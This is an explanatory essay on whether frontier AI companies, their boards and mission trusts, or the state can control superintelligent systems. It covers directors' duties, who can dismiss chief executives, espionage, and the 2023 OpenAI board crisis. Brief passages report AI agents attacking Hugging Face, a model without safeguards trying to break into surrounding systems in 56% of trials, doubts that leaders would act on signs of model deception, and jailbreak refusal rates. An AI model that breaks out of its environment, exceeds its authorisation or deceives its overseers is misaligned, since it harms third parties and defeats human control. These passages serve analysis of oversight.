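# Whether private AI companies and nonprofit boards can safely control superintelligent systems

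## What it means to control a frontier AI company

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In late 2026, the leading American ones include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Safe Superintelligence, a smaller startup, is trying to join them. OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual governance structures. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, while a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of its board. The legal scholar Gad Weiss writes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that such arrangements are meant to shield decision-makers from pressure to maximise shareholders' returns. Critics think no startup or charity board should make decisions this important. Defenders reply that the state can supervise private companies,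 and that a state monopoly would be more dangerous.

A superintelligence is an AI system much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, but AI companies plan as though one were near. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI published an essay proposing limits on how intelligent a superintelligence may become relative to people. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun doubt that this approach will produce superintelligence, because they think models that learn mainly from text lack the understanding of the physical world that human intelligence depends on.

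The question of control does not have to wait for that dispute to end, because the developers already face these decisions with the models they have:

- Starting a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that developers should train a system only if they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.
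- Using a model inside the company. Staff can put a finished model to work on code and research before any outsider sees it, so holding back a release does not remove the risk.
- Releasing the model to customers.
- Securing the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run it, and no later vote of a board can undo a theft.
- Supplying a military, and on what terms.
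- Stopping. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to do safety and security work, at a real competitive cost. It also says that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

Controlling a company is different from controlling an AI system. A board can give orders to the staff, but the staff must also be able to monitor the model and shut it down. Operators lose control when AI systems act outside what they authorised and they cannot promptly detect or stop them, and good company law does not restore that control. OpenAI concedes in its November essay that a system far beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if it is perfectly aligned, meaning it has the aims its makers intended. The most a sound board can do about that danger is refuse to build the system or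 stop in time.

### What directors do, and for whom

A corporation's directors oversee its chief executive, who runs the company from day to day. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a startup's board hires and fires senior managers, approves budgets and pay, and advises on large choices such as a sale of the company. Venture capital investors usually insist on board seats, and the board answers to the stockholders, who are often those same investors. The chief executive often has a seat too. Altman sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sits on Anthropic's.

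Outside directors judge a chief executive largely on information that he and his staff supply. Weiss considers this a weakness of any plan that gives control to disinterested outsiders. They may have fewer conflicts of interest than the founders, but they know less about the product, and ignorance can cause a safety failure as easily as greed can.

Directors owe the organization they serve legal duties of loyalty and care, called fiduciary duties. Loyalty forbids them to put their own interests ahead of the organization's, and care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, but neither duty requires their decisions to be right. Under the business judgment rule, American courts will not replace a board's decision with their own if the directors had no personal stake and informed themselves properly. A board that studied troubling test results and released the model anyway would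 very probably have broken no duty to its stockholders. The same is true of a board that held the model back and lost a great deal of money.

In an ordinary corporation, directors serve the company for the benefit of its stockholders, who can sue them, usually on the company's behalf. Weiss argues that people largely overstate how much this prevents directors from choosing caution when it costs money. Even on a strict reading of the law in Delaware, where most startups incorporate, directors may consider safety and ethics if they can plausibly present the choice as good for the company's long-term value. Lawsuits are also rare because courts defer to directors, startups can have investors sign away the right to sue, and Silicon Valley investors worry about getting a reputation for fighting founders.

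A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a PBC, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, states that its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. No formula determines how much weight each receives, and under Delaware law a decision satisfies the directors' duty if it is informed and disinterested and at least one person of sound judgment would approve it.

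The beneficiaries of a PBC's purpose cannot sue to enforce the balance. Delaware allows only stockholders to bring that lawsuit, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic (2026) went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, so at that price investors would together need about 24,100 shares. A member of the public could not sue because the directors had given humanity's interests too little weight, but could still sue over an injury the company had caused them.

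A nonprofit's directors serve its charitable purpose, which for the OpenAI Foundation is "to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" (artificial general intelligence is, roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work). The state attorney general is the main enforcer of that purpose, because a nonprofit has no owners who could sue and the public usually lacks standing. Weiss recounts that campaigners trying to block OpenAI's restructuring in April 2025 addressed their letter to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. A purpose this broad gives an enforcer little basis for judging a particular decision, because a director could defend either releasing or withholding a powerful model as a benefit to humanity.

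A nonprofit can also be the parent of a business. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the company beneath the OpenAI Foundation is a public benefit corporation (PBC) with the same mission. The parent's directors serve the charity, the subsidiary's directors owe the duties of a PBC's directors, and anyone on both boards has both sets of duties.

Weiss concludes that policymakers should pay less attention to legal form and more to how a particular company actually distributes power. He seems to be right about litigation, where the forms would differ less than they do on paper. But they may still matter in the boardroom. A director who wants to delay a launch is in a better position if she can cite a written purpose that covers her reasons, rather than having to present them as a forecast of long-term profit.

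### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the legal right to make decisions such as appointing directors, dismissing a chief executive or stopping a release. Effective control is the ability to enforce a decision when employees, investors, partners or the state resist it.

Suppose a charity appoints every director of Northlight, a fictional startup that rents all its computing from one supplier. A safety test goes badly, and the directors vote to halt a training run. The supplier threatens to give Northlight's reserved chips to a competitor, investors withhold the next round of funding, and the head of research warns that half her team will leave with her. Within a week, the directors let the run continue. They still have formal control of Northlight, because they have the same legal rights as before and could order another halt tomorrow, but they lack effective control.

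Weiss names money, computing power and the staff's knowledge as the sources of leverage in a case like this. He adds that the pressure works even on directors whose interests match society's perfectly. If defying the investors would cause the company to fail, a conscientious director may decide that a compromised company with a mission is better than no company.

The strength of each lever depends on the company and the moment. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its public offering and still had $131 billion of it, so no single investor could have quickly left it short of money by withholding funds. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, and a board that wanted to slow down would have to deal with those contracts.

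### Who can dismiss the chief executive

The power to dismiss the chief executive is a reasonable first test of formal control. Without it, a board has no final sanction if the chief executive ignores its other decisions. The table shows who held this power at the end of November 2026.

| Developer | Who can dismiss its chief executive | Who chooses those people | Separate body to protect a mission |
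| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The board of OpenAI Group PBC | The OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Anthropic's board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; stockholders elect the rest, and the founders' joint share carries 50.1% of those votes | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind | The management of Alphabet, its parent, under Alphabet's board | Alphabet's stockholders; its founders hold shares with extra votes | None |
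| Meta | Meta's board | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes | None |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | SpaceX's management for the head of the unit; only holders of SpaceX's Class B shares for Elon Musk himself | Musk, who holds most of the Class B votes | None |
| Safe Superintelligence | Presumably its board | Not public | None known |

Two of the rows rely more on general company law than on documents about the company itself. Google DeepMind is a division of a larger group, and a parent company's managers ordinarily appoint and remove the heads of its divisions. Safe Superintelligence is not listed on a stock exchange, so it does not have to disclose publicly who holds its voting rights.

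At OpenAI and Anthropic, the body that protects the mission acts through the directors it chooses. The Foundation appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, but Not For Private Gain's *November update* points out that its right to remove them is not exclusive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that Anthropic's trust has no direct power to dismiss the company's CEO, Dario Amodei. If the directors refused to dismiss him, the trustees would have to replace enough of them and wait for the new ones to vote, which would give staff and investors time to organise.

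Amodei shares the founders' 50.1% with six other founders, and each has one vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. On that reading, the trust's majority on the board is less secure than it appears in the table.

The other companies have nothing comparable. Fan and Nguyen (2025) counted xAI with OpenAI and Anthropic among the startups whose unusual structures reflected worries about AI safety, but *Fortune* reported in February 2026 that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had acquired xAI. *Fortune* also noted that Meta and Alphabet both have dual-class shares, which typically give founders and insiders ten or twenty votes a share and ordinary investors one.

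Meta's board could lawfully dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then use his votes to replace the board. SpaceX protects Musk further. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives Class B shares ten votes each and the right to elect a majority of the directors. Fortune (2026) reported from the filing in May that Musk had 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity, and JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026) reports that an amended version in June put his votes above 82%. Only the Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman, so in practice he could be removed only if he voted for it.

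Lucian Bebchuk, a corporate governance scholar at Harvard Law School, told Reuters that this clause is uncommon (Wang and Binnie, 2026, *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*). Usually the board decides on dismissal, and a controlling owner relies on his power to replace the board. Other experts cautioned Reuters that the clause's full effect would depend on details in SpaceX's founding documents. The arrangement may also outlast Musk. According to *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026), a blogger's analysis of the filing, Class B shares lose their extra votes when sold to an outsider but keep them when they pass to his family or to trusts that he or his family controls.

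Supporters of dual-class shares say the structure lets a founder plan beyond the next set of financial results, and this argument has some force for AI. A founder whom nobody can outvote could stop a training run or hold back a profitable model without fear of dismissal. His formal control would be closer to effective control than that of most charity boards, though his engineers could still leave. But the same votes protect him if he decides to continue. No trustee or charity director has a right to overrule Musk or Zuckerberg, so an outsider who wants either man to halt a training run has to persuade him or turn to the state.

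## The case against leaving superintelligence to startups and nonprofit boards

In *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the US government will step in without being asked and will be leading the development of superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thinks it will probably contract with AI companies and cloud providers, much as it does with the makers of military aircraft. He calls this effort "The Project" and compares it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

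Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also argues that private control would be dangerous. In his view, startups are good at turning research into products and unfit to run a country's most important defence programme. He trusts charity boards no more than chief executives, and objects to "random CEOs (or random nonprofit boards) with the nuclear button". His case comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

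1. Superintelligence would give whoever controls it decisive military power.
2. A startup cannot protect it from a foreign state's spies.
3. A private chain of command lacks checks that have stood the test of time.
4. Commercial rivalry would prevent companies from holding back in a crisis.
5. Private control of superintelligence is therefore unsafe.

Espionage, weak command and rivalry are separate dangers. If superintelligence would bring decisive military power, any one of them might make private control unsafe, and Aschenbrenner comes close to saying that espionage alone does. A critic has to answer all three or show that the military stakes are lower than Aschenbrenner claims.

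Aschenbrenner has worked in the AI industry and has a financial stake in it. According to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025), he joined an OpenAI team in 2023 that studied how to control AI far smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He says he had shared a brainstorming document with three outside researchers, which was normal at the company, and was really fired for an earlier memo warning that OpenAI's security could not stop foreign actors from stealing its model weights. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal and disputed many of his claims.

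He launched an investment fund at the same time as the essays. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, with holdings in chip, power and data-centre companies, and a spokesperson said he had put almost all his own wealth into it. The fund suggests he believes his forecast, but it also gives him a reason to persuade others that huge spending on AI is coming, so his premises need checking against other evidence.

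### Military power

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. Nobody can test these predictions until superintelligence exists, but evidence from existing models can show whether frontier AI already matters to national security. The clearest evidence in 2026 comes from OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6 Astra model.

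OpenAI has a policy, the Preparedness Framework, for deciding when a model's dangerous abilities call for stronger safeguards. Its highest level is "Critical". On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, a model can qualify in either of two ways:

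- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Security researchers call such flaws zero-days, because the software's maker has had no time to fix them.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when a person gives it only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. The model might have seen some of the answers during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. On that test, Astra took control of the target software far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that began when a browser opened a web file, escaped the browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the computer. It also turned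 an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control.

These are OpenAI's own results. The company had an incentive to apply the designation, which advertised the model's power, but also an incentive to avoid it, because the extra safeguards delayed the model's release. If the results are sound, a private company now owns a tool for work that intelligence agencies value highly. The results do not show that such a tool would decide a war. Defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws, and breaking into computers does not by itself defeat an army or disable a nuclear deterrent.

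Private companies already build fighter aircraft and run nuclear power stations under state supervision. National-security stakes are a good reason to supervise an AI company too. But to show that no supervised company could be trusted, Aschenbrenner needs the stronger claim that superintelligence would overwhelm every other form of power.

His reasoning is that once models can do the work of AI researchers, millions of copies could compress a decade of progress into a year, which would turn a small lead into a huge one. Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus suggests that at least one developer is building its business around AI that does AI research. In February 2025, insiders at frontier developers told Harris and Harris (*America's Superintelligence Project*, 2025) that AI had written as much as half of their company's code, and that they expected the share to reach three-quarters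 by the end of that year.

The share of code that models write is a poor measure of research, though. Models may write the routine parts while people choose the experiments and interpret the results, so a company could reach 90% without making discoveries much faster. The insiders' figures are consistent with an approaching acceleration, but a very good programming tool would also produce them.

### The bomb and the power station

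Critics of the nuclear comparison say AI is more like electricity. Every modern army depends on electricity, yet the United States never developed it in a secret government laboratory, and private companies generate most of the country's power. The same is true of steel, computing and the internet. The state buys these things on the open market, adds secret designs and specialised equipment, and guards the finished weapon. If AI is a general-purpose input like these, the government could combine commercial models with its own classified data and tools and protect the result without owning the industry.

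The strength of this objection depends on how much work it takes to turn a general model into a weapon. Bombers and submarines need a great deal of further work, but cyberattacks seem to need much less, because Astra's hacking ability is part of the same model that OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI restricts customers' use of that ability by limiting access, monitoring use and training the model to refuse. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

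Model weights, unlike a power station, can be copied. Anyone who stole them would escape the developer's access limits and monitoring, and Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, points out that the thief could also remove the model's safety training. If a foreign government stole a model like Astra, it would have much of the finished weapon, and guarding the Pentagon's own applications would come too late.

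The bomb is also an imperfect comparison. Someone who controls a nuclear weapon chooses a target and decides whether to fire, but someone who controls a superintelligence could ask it for almost anything, including a business plan or a vaccine. Harris and Harris note that codes and keys suit the first kind of decision much better than the second. An AI company's board also exercises its power through many separate decisions, not a single launch order.

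Aschenbrenner admits that his plan would be unusually private by the standard of the nuclear model, in which private contractors make parts for weapons but may never possess a complete one. He also expects companies to sell civilian versions of superintelligence once the most dangerous period has passed, as Boeing used its experience with military bombers to build the 707 airliner. He and the defenders of the electricity comparison both expect private firms to do much of the work, but they disagree about who should command the most capable systems before anyone knows whether those systems are safe to sell.

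A newsletter essay, *The AI guys meet national security* (2024), criticizes the comparison on different grounds. It accepts that Aschenbrenner is sincere but doubts that American politics would accommodate his project, since data centres on the scale he imagines would need permits, environmental approval and a great deal of political goodwill. This objection weakens his forecast but has little effect on the safety argument, because private control could be unsafe even if the government never acts.

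Aschenbrenner says people could not begin to understand how a superintelligence behaves, yet he expects it to serve the United States against China. If nobody can make such a system obey, it matters much less who owns it. He thinks this problem is difficult but solvable, and both his fear of private control and his hope for public control depend on his being right.

### Espionage

People who argue that startups cannot keep their models from foreign spies usually measure security on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop from stealing its weights.

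| Security level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Those same powers' top-priority operations |

SL4 and SL5 involve the same attackers, but SL5 assumes they will put more resources into a single target, and a superintelligence would presumably be worth their greatest effort. SL5 therefore calls for drastic measures, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, disabling most communication in hardware, and blocking the faint electromagnetic or sound signals that spies can use to reconstruct data. Even then, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) claims only that SL5 could plausibly stop attacks by the most capable states.

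Companies seem to be well short of SL5. Thiergart, who helps lead an industry group that wants to make SL5 possible, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much further behind. This was her personal judgment, since the companies had not published their levels. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also says that the best current practice falls short of SL5.

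Security has probably improved since then. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) among the protections OpenAI added for Astra. But a security level describes the whole system, and an attacker who cannot read an encrypted file may bribe someone who can. An expert whom Harris and Harris interviewed before their April 2025 report thought SL4 would take at least a year and a half to two years and a massive investment. On that estimate, a company that started when the report appeared would reach SL4 in October 2026 at the earliest. He thought SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres.

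Model weights may be easier to protect than developers' secret techniques for training better models with less computing power, which a researcher can memorize and take with her. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways such knowledge could leak, many of which involve people rather than computers. It also reports that between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A spy who obtained a few years' worth of these discoveries could save a rival country a great deal of time and money.

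Harris and Harris write that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier AI developer. They also report that, during an earlier investigation, company insiders told them foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone copy the company's most valuable weights unnoticed. He said that managers left the flaws open for months and that he did not know whether they had since been fixed.

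The 2025 report draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces soldiers. The research also included a visit to a $2 billion data centre with some of the soldiers. One special forces operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of such a facility, and the data centre's head of security said that it would then take at least six months to get running again. The report leaves most of its sources unnamed and blacks out many technical details. This is reasonable, since the details might help a reader carry out the attack, but it prevents outsiders from telling how many sources had direct knowledge and how many were repeating the same rumour.

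Outsiders can check some of the supporting cases. The report cites a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets to benefit Chinese firms and who, according to Thiergart, took more than 500 documents on chip design. It also cites Chinese state-backed hackers who obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that gave access to customers' cloud data, and a Chinese group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI's staff. These cases show that China wants American technology and sometimes gets it, but none involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. Harris and Harris also advise officials to assume that China already knows every American developer's secret techniques. That may be sensible for someone designing defences, but it is an assumption rather than a finding.

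A modest form of the premise about espionage is probably true, namely that no startup can reach the highest security levels on its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that companies can reach the lower levels alone and might need government help with the top two. Thiergart thinks companies can manage up to Security Level 4 but will have to work with the government on Level 5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach the highest level. The state could help without taking over the company's decisions. An intelligence agency could vet a company's staff, test its defences and warn it about spies while the company's board still decided which models to train.

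Government methods also have drawbacks. Thiergart says that American security clearances take too long for the AI industry, that many essential researchers are not US citizens, and that separating teams as strictly as secret programmes usually do would slow research unacceptably. State programmes can also leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb while he was helping to design it.

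### The chain of command

Aschenbrenner makes a conservative argument against private command of superintelligence, which is that companies lack checks as old as those on governments. Courts, constitutions, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, and the United States already relies on them to restrain an army that could seize power by force. He adds that the special governance structures at AI companies collapsed at their first test, referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

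One failure is weak evidence about every possible board, but he is right that these structures have little track record. Outside checks are also weak, since courts rarely overrule directors. Internal oversight may be no better. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the board only pretended to oversee the company, although some current employees disagreed.

The state's existing checks might not constrain whoever controls superintelligence, because they rely heavily on people who can refuse to cooperate. Aschenbrenner argues that a chief executive with superintelligence might not need his employees' cooperation to overthrow the government, since AI would have taken over most of their work. The same reasoning applies to a president whose AI systems had replaced soldiers and civil servants. Harris and Harris similarly argue that the political appointee in charge of a national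 project might hold more power than any leader in history, under a constitution written without such power in mind.

A government has advantages that a company lacks. Voters can remove it, Congress can cut off its money, and it has a recognised right to command military force. These are good grounds for wanting elected officials somewhere in the chain of command. They are weaker grounds for giving the government full control, because no one has shown that existing checks could restrain a government with superintelligence.

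### Rivalry and restraint

To illustrate the danger of rivalry, Aschenbrenner imagines a developer whose safety tests give ambiguous results. Its leaders are considering delaying the next training run by three months when they learn that China has stolen its model weights and is racing ahead. He doubts that companies competing for customers and investors would wait, and fears that at least one would proceed regardless of what the others did. He also considers ordinary regulation too slow for a situation that changes every week.

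OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows that competition does not always prevent restraint. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. It held back a larger run for longer, restarting it on 28 August after setting stricter safety and security requirements. A company may also have a commercial reason to stop after a public failure, because another one could drive away customers and prompt regulators to act.

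The test was much milder than the crisis Aschenbrenner imagines, because OpenAI gave up only weeks and no known foreign rival was about to overtake it. OpenAI then released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), less than four weeks after first warning that the model might be Critical. OpenAI wrote the threshold, assessed the model and decided that its own safeguards were good enough, while it stood to gain from selling the model. The release may still have been sound. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of trials, and Astra never did.

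Many of the insiders who spoke to Harris and Harris doubted that their leaders, under pressure, would act on signs that a model was deceiving them. One former OpenAI researcher, who said he was guessing, thought the company's leaders had calculated that they would be punished only mildly for weak security but would lose their chance of power and glory if they fell behind.

If American developers merged into a single national project, they would no longer risk losing customers to one another by waiting, and the project could use some of its lead over China to work on safety. But it would still be racing China, and fear of losing a war could make officials as impatient as company executives. Aschenbrenner wants the project to win that race. Harris and Harris, who also want the United States to stay ahead, concede that such a project might have to deploy its systems before anyone had worked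 out how to control them.

Rivalry gives companies a strong reason to cut corners, but the 2026 pauses suggest that it doesn't always prevent restraint. A rule that binds every company could reduce the pressure to cut corners, since none would lose ground to a domestic competitor by obeying it. Aschenbrenner's objection that regulation is slow applies less to a rule written before the crisis, such as a requirement to stop training when a model fails a particular test.

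### The missing comparison with the state

Even if all four premises are true, they establish only that private control is inadequate. To conclude that the government should take over, Aschenbrenner also needs the premise that a government would handle the same dangers better, because every feasible arrangement might be unsafe and government control might be the worst of them.

Aschenbrenner says he is not confident that a government project would be competent, and that nobody may be up to the task, but he considers such a project the only sane option. His own account of the Manhattan Project is hardly reassuring. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, officials took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research. For months in 1941, an American committee ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable. The full effort did not begin until that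 December.

Harris and Harris found similar doubts among people closer to the present government. Most of the energy, defence and national-security specialists they asked, including some officials, did not think the government would run a superintelligence project well from day to day. Frontier AI changes quickly, and the government is slow to hire people and commit money. Harris and Harris propose that the government supervise the project at a high level and closely monitor its security, its control over the AI and its chain of command, while private developers supply the technical expertise.

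They also want the United States to be able to choose not to build superintelligence at all if it seems unlikely that anyone could control it. They say the country does not yet have that option, but they think better intelligence on China's progress might create it. Aschenbrenner gives the option little weight because he expects China to go ahead regardless. If he is wrong about China, or if the two countries could verify a mutual halt, the failings of startups and nonprofit boards would be a reason to stop the work rather than give it to someone else.

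## OpenAI, November 2023: the board that dismissed its chief executive

On Friday 17 November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He was reinstated within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. Aschenbrenner uses this failure as an argument against nonprofit boards. The law firm that the new directors hired to review the affair agreed that the original board had acted within its rights. This is the clearest case so far of a board having formal but not effective control of a frontier developer.

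OpenAI's business was then a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*'s 2025 survey of AI law, explains that investors such as Microsoft had agreed to cap their profits at 100 times what they put in. OpenAI advised them to think of an investment as something like a donation. Investors had no seats on the nonprofit's board, which oversaw the whole organization.

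### Five days in November

The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. MacLellan (2023), in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, lists the others as Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted for dismissal, giving exactly the four votes needed for a majority.

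According to Brockman (Fortune, 2023), Altman joined a video meeting at noon on Friday with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. In its public announcement, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the directors. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair, but asked him to stay on as president. Brockman resigned the same day.

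Over the weekend, the company told its staff that the board had dismissed Altman over a breakdown in communication, not over malfeasance or the company's financial, safety or security practices. Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco. In *The New Yorker*'s April 2026 investigation, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* summarises, he said his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day.

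Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI $13 billion, was still trying to get Altman and Brockman reinstated late on Sunday, according to Fortune (2023). The talks failed, and the directors chose Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch, as their second interim chief executive in three days. Hours later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, "together with colleagues".

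On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter telling the directors to resign. The signatories wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them that it had positions for everyone. Of about 770 employees, 738 eventually signed. According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as retold in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 (*因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？*, 2026), Murati signed first and Sutskever also signed. Hao drew on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, over 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff.

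The same day, Nadella signalled that Microsoft would have more influence over how OpenAI was governed. "Surprises are bad," he said (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*).

The employees also had money at stake. They were waiting to sell some of their shares to outside investors, a rare chance to cash out. *Amoral Drift* recounts that after the dismissal, investors began pulling out of such deals and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. The sale closed in February 2024, after Altman had returned, and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year. Shares worth $1 million at the old price would have fetched about $2.8 million at the new one.

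On Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Altman later testified he would return only if the old directors left and OpenAI got a "stable" board that "would work with me". Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, but Altman did not get everything he wanted. D'Angelo kept his seat, and neither Altman nor Brockman immediately regained his own. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat.

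### What the witnesses said

The directors gave almost no details in public that November. Toner said in May 2024 that after years of misleading statements, all four had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", according to Fortune (2024). Several of the people involved testified in spring 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. A jury rejected Musk's claims that May, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"*.

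Fortune (2026) reported that Toner testified that a starting point was Sutskever confiding his own concerns, and that the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior". Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters (2026). 97.9 WEVE reported that he set out his complaints in a 52-page document and testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe artificial general intelligence.

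McCauley described three groups of concerns: Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and worries senior managers had brought to the board. She had joined in 2018 believing the nonprofit structure would resist pressure from investors, but the structure depended on executives keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

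Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports a more specific allegation, that Altman had told Murati OpenAI's lawyers had agreed to let a new model skip the company's internal safety board. Asked under oath whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no.

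Altman denied that the board had fired him for lying. He blamed miscommunication and a loss of trust, and said he considered himself honest.

Musk's lawyers wanted to discredit Altman, and Musk owns a rival company. Sutskever and Murati have also founded rivals, which gives them some reason to speak badly of Altman. But Sutskever testified that he still owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he could lose a lot of money by harming the company. The witnesses' accounts also agree on the main complaint. It is reasonable to believe the directors sincerely distrusted Altman, although that does not prove every allegation against him.

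The two sides saw the board's job differently, as their dispute over ChatGPT's release shows. Toner told the Swiss broadcaster SRF (*Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*) that she learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, Taylor and Summers replied for the new board that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had already been out for eight months and that nobody could have foreseen the chatbot's commercial success. Their reply is a fair answer to the charge that the release was reckless, but not to Toner's complaint that the directors learned about an important product in the same way as the public.

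### The WilmerHale review

A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, when it announced that Altman was rejoining the board.

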